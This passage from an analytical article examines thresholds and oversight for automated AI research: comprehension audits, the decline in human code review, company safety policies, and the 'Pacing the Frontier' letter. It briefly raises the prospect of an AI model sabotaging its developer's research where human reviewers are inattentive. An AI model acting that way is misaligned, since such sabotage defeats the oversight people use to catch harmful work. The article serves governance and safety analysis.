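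Bodkin and colleagues would test understanding instead. They point out that level 4 requires a person to supervise and approve work but not to understand it, and they regard approval without understanding as meaningless. In their proposed "comprehension audit", independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible at short notice, in a meeting that might last up to 90 minutes. The staff can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the design, the code and the research process, at least one of them must show a thorough understanding. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because no one can fully do that yet.

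If the staff fail, the company must suspend release of every system that depends on the work, including internal use, until they have put the problem right. Auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If the staff would fail on a share *f* of the company's work, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

With *f* at 25%, 17 audits would find a failure 99% of the time. With *f* at 5%, the same certainty takes 90 audits.

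Bodkin and colleagues also examined whether human review was declining in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers wrote about a third as many comments per line of AI-assisted code as they had per line in early 2024. However, comments on code with no detected AI use had also fallen by more than half, and reviewers may comment less on longer changes. In the full sample, people reviewed under 30% of changes from accounts that submit them in bulk, compared with about 80% of ordinary changes with no sign of AI.

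No AI company has tried comprehension audits. Staff could study for them, and auditors who depend on the company for access might be reluctant to fail anyone. An audit also can't show that people influence the research, since a team could understand a plan and never change it. But a team that understands the research plans could notice a dangerous one and stop it, which matters more for safety than who came up with the plan.

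### Capability or practice

A threshold based on what a system could do without people is harder to evade than one based on how a company uses it in practice, because keeping an employee there to press a button makes no difference. But someone has to run the unassisted trials, and a company may be reluctant to let its best model work on frontier training alone just to find out whether it can.

Whether capability or actual use should trigger a response depends on the danger. Security should depend on what a model can do, because a thief who steals it gets all its capabilities, however cautiously its developer used it. An AI could sabotage a company's research only if it had access and inattentive reviewers, so limits on what agents may do alone should depend on how the company uses them. A mediocre model running as 30,000 copies with one tired reviewer could pose a greater sabotage risk than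 an excellent model that isn't connected to anything.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a claim of autonomous self-improvement must specify how much humans are involved and where in the process. Where matters because an hour a person spends choosing a project's aim at the start can influence it much more than an hour of approvals at the end.

### Different consequences need different lines

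Suppose that a given level of autonomy has a probability *p* of leading to serious harm *H*, and that a response costs *C* and would prevent a share *q* of the harm. The response is worth its cost if

$$p > \frac{C}{qH}$$

The table applies this to some invented figures, with the harm set at 1,000 units.

| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
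| Report to a regulator | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| Much stronger security | 20 | 20% | 10% |
| Halt by all leading companies | 200 | 80% | 25% |
| Halt by one company | 200 | 20% | 100% |

The figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but their ranking is plausible. Reporting makes sense at a level of autonomy far too low to justify a halt. A company that halts alone bears much of the loss and prevents little of the harm, because its rivals carry on, so it would halt only if it were certain.

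The companies' own policies attach different consequences to levels that sound alike:

| Policy | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI R&D-4, junior researcher | Security at the company's third safety level, and a written argument that the model's own aims don't make it dangerous |
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI R&D-5, dramatic acceleration | At least fourth-level security, meant to stop theft by hostile states, and probably a similar argument |
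| OpenAI, 2025 | High | Stronger safeguards, after which the company can release the model |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Critical | A halt until the company has specified good enough safeguards |
| Google, 2026 | Acceleration and automation levels | Recommended security, stricter for automation |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All research staff replaced, or pace doubled | The company's own plans, plus recommendations for the industry that it doesn't promise to follow alone |

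Crossing Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold would have required little new from the company except the written argument, because it already applied third-level security to its strongest models in 2025. That is a mild response to an AI that could do a new researcher's entire job. Anthropic could have required the same response at a much lower level, such as when an AI can do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The company would then have had some practice with its safeguards before it had to rely on them.

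In 2026 Anthropic raised its threshold and made the consequences of crossing it less binding on itself. The old policy required the company to meet a stated security standard once the threshold was crossed. Under the new policy, some of the strictest measures are recommendations for all developers to adopt together. This fits the table of invented figures, in which a halt by all developers is worthwhile much sooner than a halt by one company. But the recommendations have no effect until other developers adopt them, and there was no such agreement when Anthropic declared in November that its threshold had been met.

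OpenAI's policy has a similar exception, which lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable protection. The LessWrong critique calls this an escape hatch, though it acknowledges that OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased.

### Too early and too late

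Field and colleagues found researchers divided over whether to have such lines at all. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, mostly from frontier companies and universities, and 20 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. One former frontier company researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", since it is crude but hard to argue with. Another participant warned that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger people fear, and the two-month horizon is a good example. The sample isn't representative, because 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part, and the interviews predate the incidents of 2026 that alarmed many in the industry.

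Setting the threshold too early has drawbacks. One researcher at a frontier AI company thought AI might automate a given part of research without much happening, in which case a ban would have delayed useful work for no benefit. False alarms would also make people less willing to respond to later alarms. But a company can usually end an unnecessary pause within weeks, whereas if the threshold is set too late, there may be nothing useful left to do.

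The time it takes to prepare a response also matters. If safeguards take *T* months to build and the time horizon doubles every *d* months, a company that needs them ready at a horizon *D* has to start at

$$D \times 2^{-T/d}$$

If *D* is 330 hours, *T* is a year and *d* is 3.5 months, work must begin when the time horizon reaches about 31 hours. That is already longer than METR could reliably measure in mid-2026.

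Several of the researchers preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, to fixed thresholds. Reports cost little, so a government could require them before anyone agrees on a threshold. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues found that the first transparency laws for frontier AI didn't focus on indicators of research automation, and that outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to publish. However, reports don't stop companies from automating further, and someone still has to decide how to respond when a report is worrying.

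Competition complicates the choice between an early and a late threshold. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does worse if it slows down alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses the decision to start self-improvement as a game in which another party faces the same choice, and argues that there aren't yet clear frameworks for predicting the likely outcomes. A shared threshold could help because no company would have to slow down first. Companies would need to be able to check whether their rivals had reached it, which favours a crude number over a judgement about research taste.

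### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They said they worried that automated research might accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results.

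The letter's signatories didn't ask for a slowdown at that time. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text, which contains no level of autonomy, rate of progress or test that would show when to use the tools. OpenAI came closest to naming a threshold in its endorsement, where it said that acceleration might at some point be so high that the world would need to pace AI development, but it gave no number for that speed.

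Leaving out a threshold probably helped the statement attract signatures. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. His colleague Micah Carroll thought people might urgently want one soon, or even an indefinite ban. They could hardly have agreed on a threshold, but both wanted the option to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, objected to the mild wording and doubted that security measures would help once self-improvement had really begun. If he is right, tools for pacing are useful only before that point, and the statement gives no way to tell when that is.

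There is a good case for building verification tools before defining the threshold, because methods for checking what happens in a rival's data centre would be useful wherever the threshold is set and may take years to develop. But if the tools are ready and the threshold isn't, governments and companies will have to agree on a threshold during an emergency, when each will know which wording would stop its competitors but not itself.

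In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, and to keep working together until safety research had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. With this approach, nobody has to measure how autonomous AI research has become before acting. However, the companies would have to agree on how to tell when safety is ahead, which may be just as hard to define.
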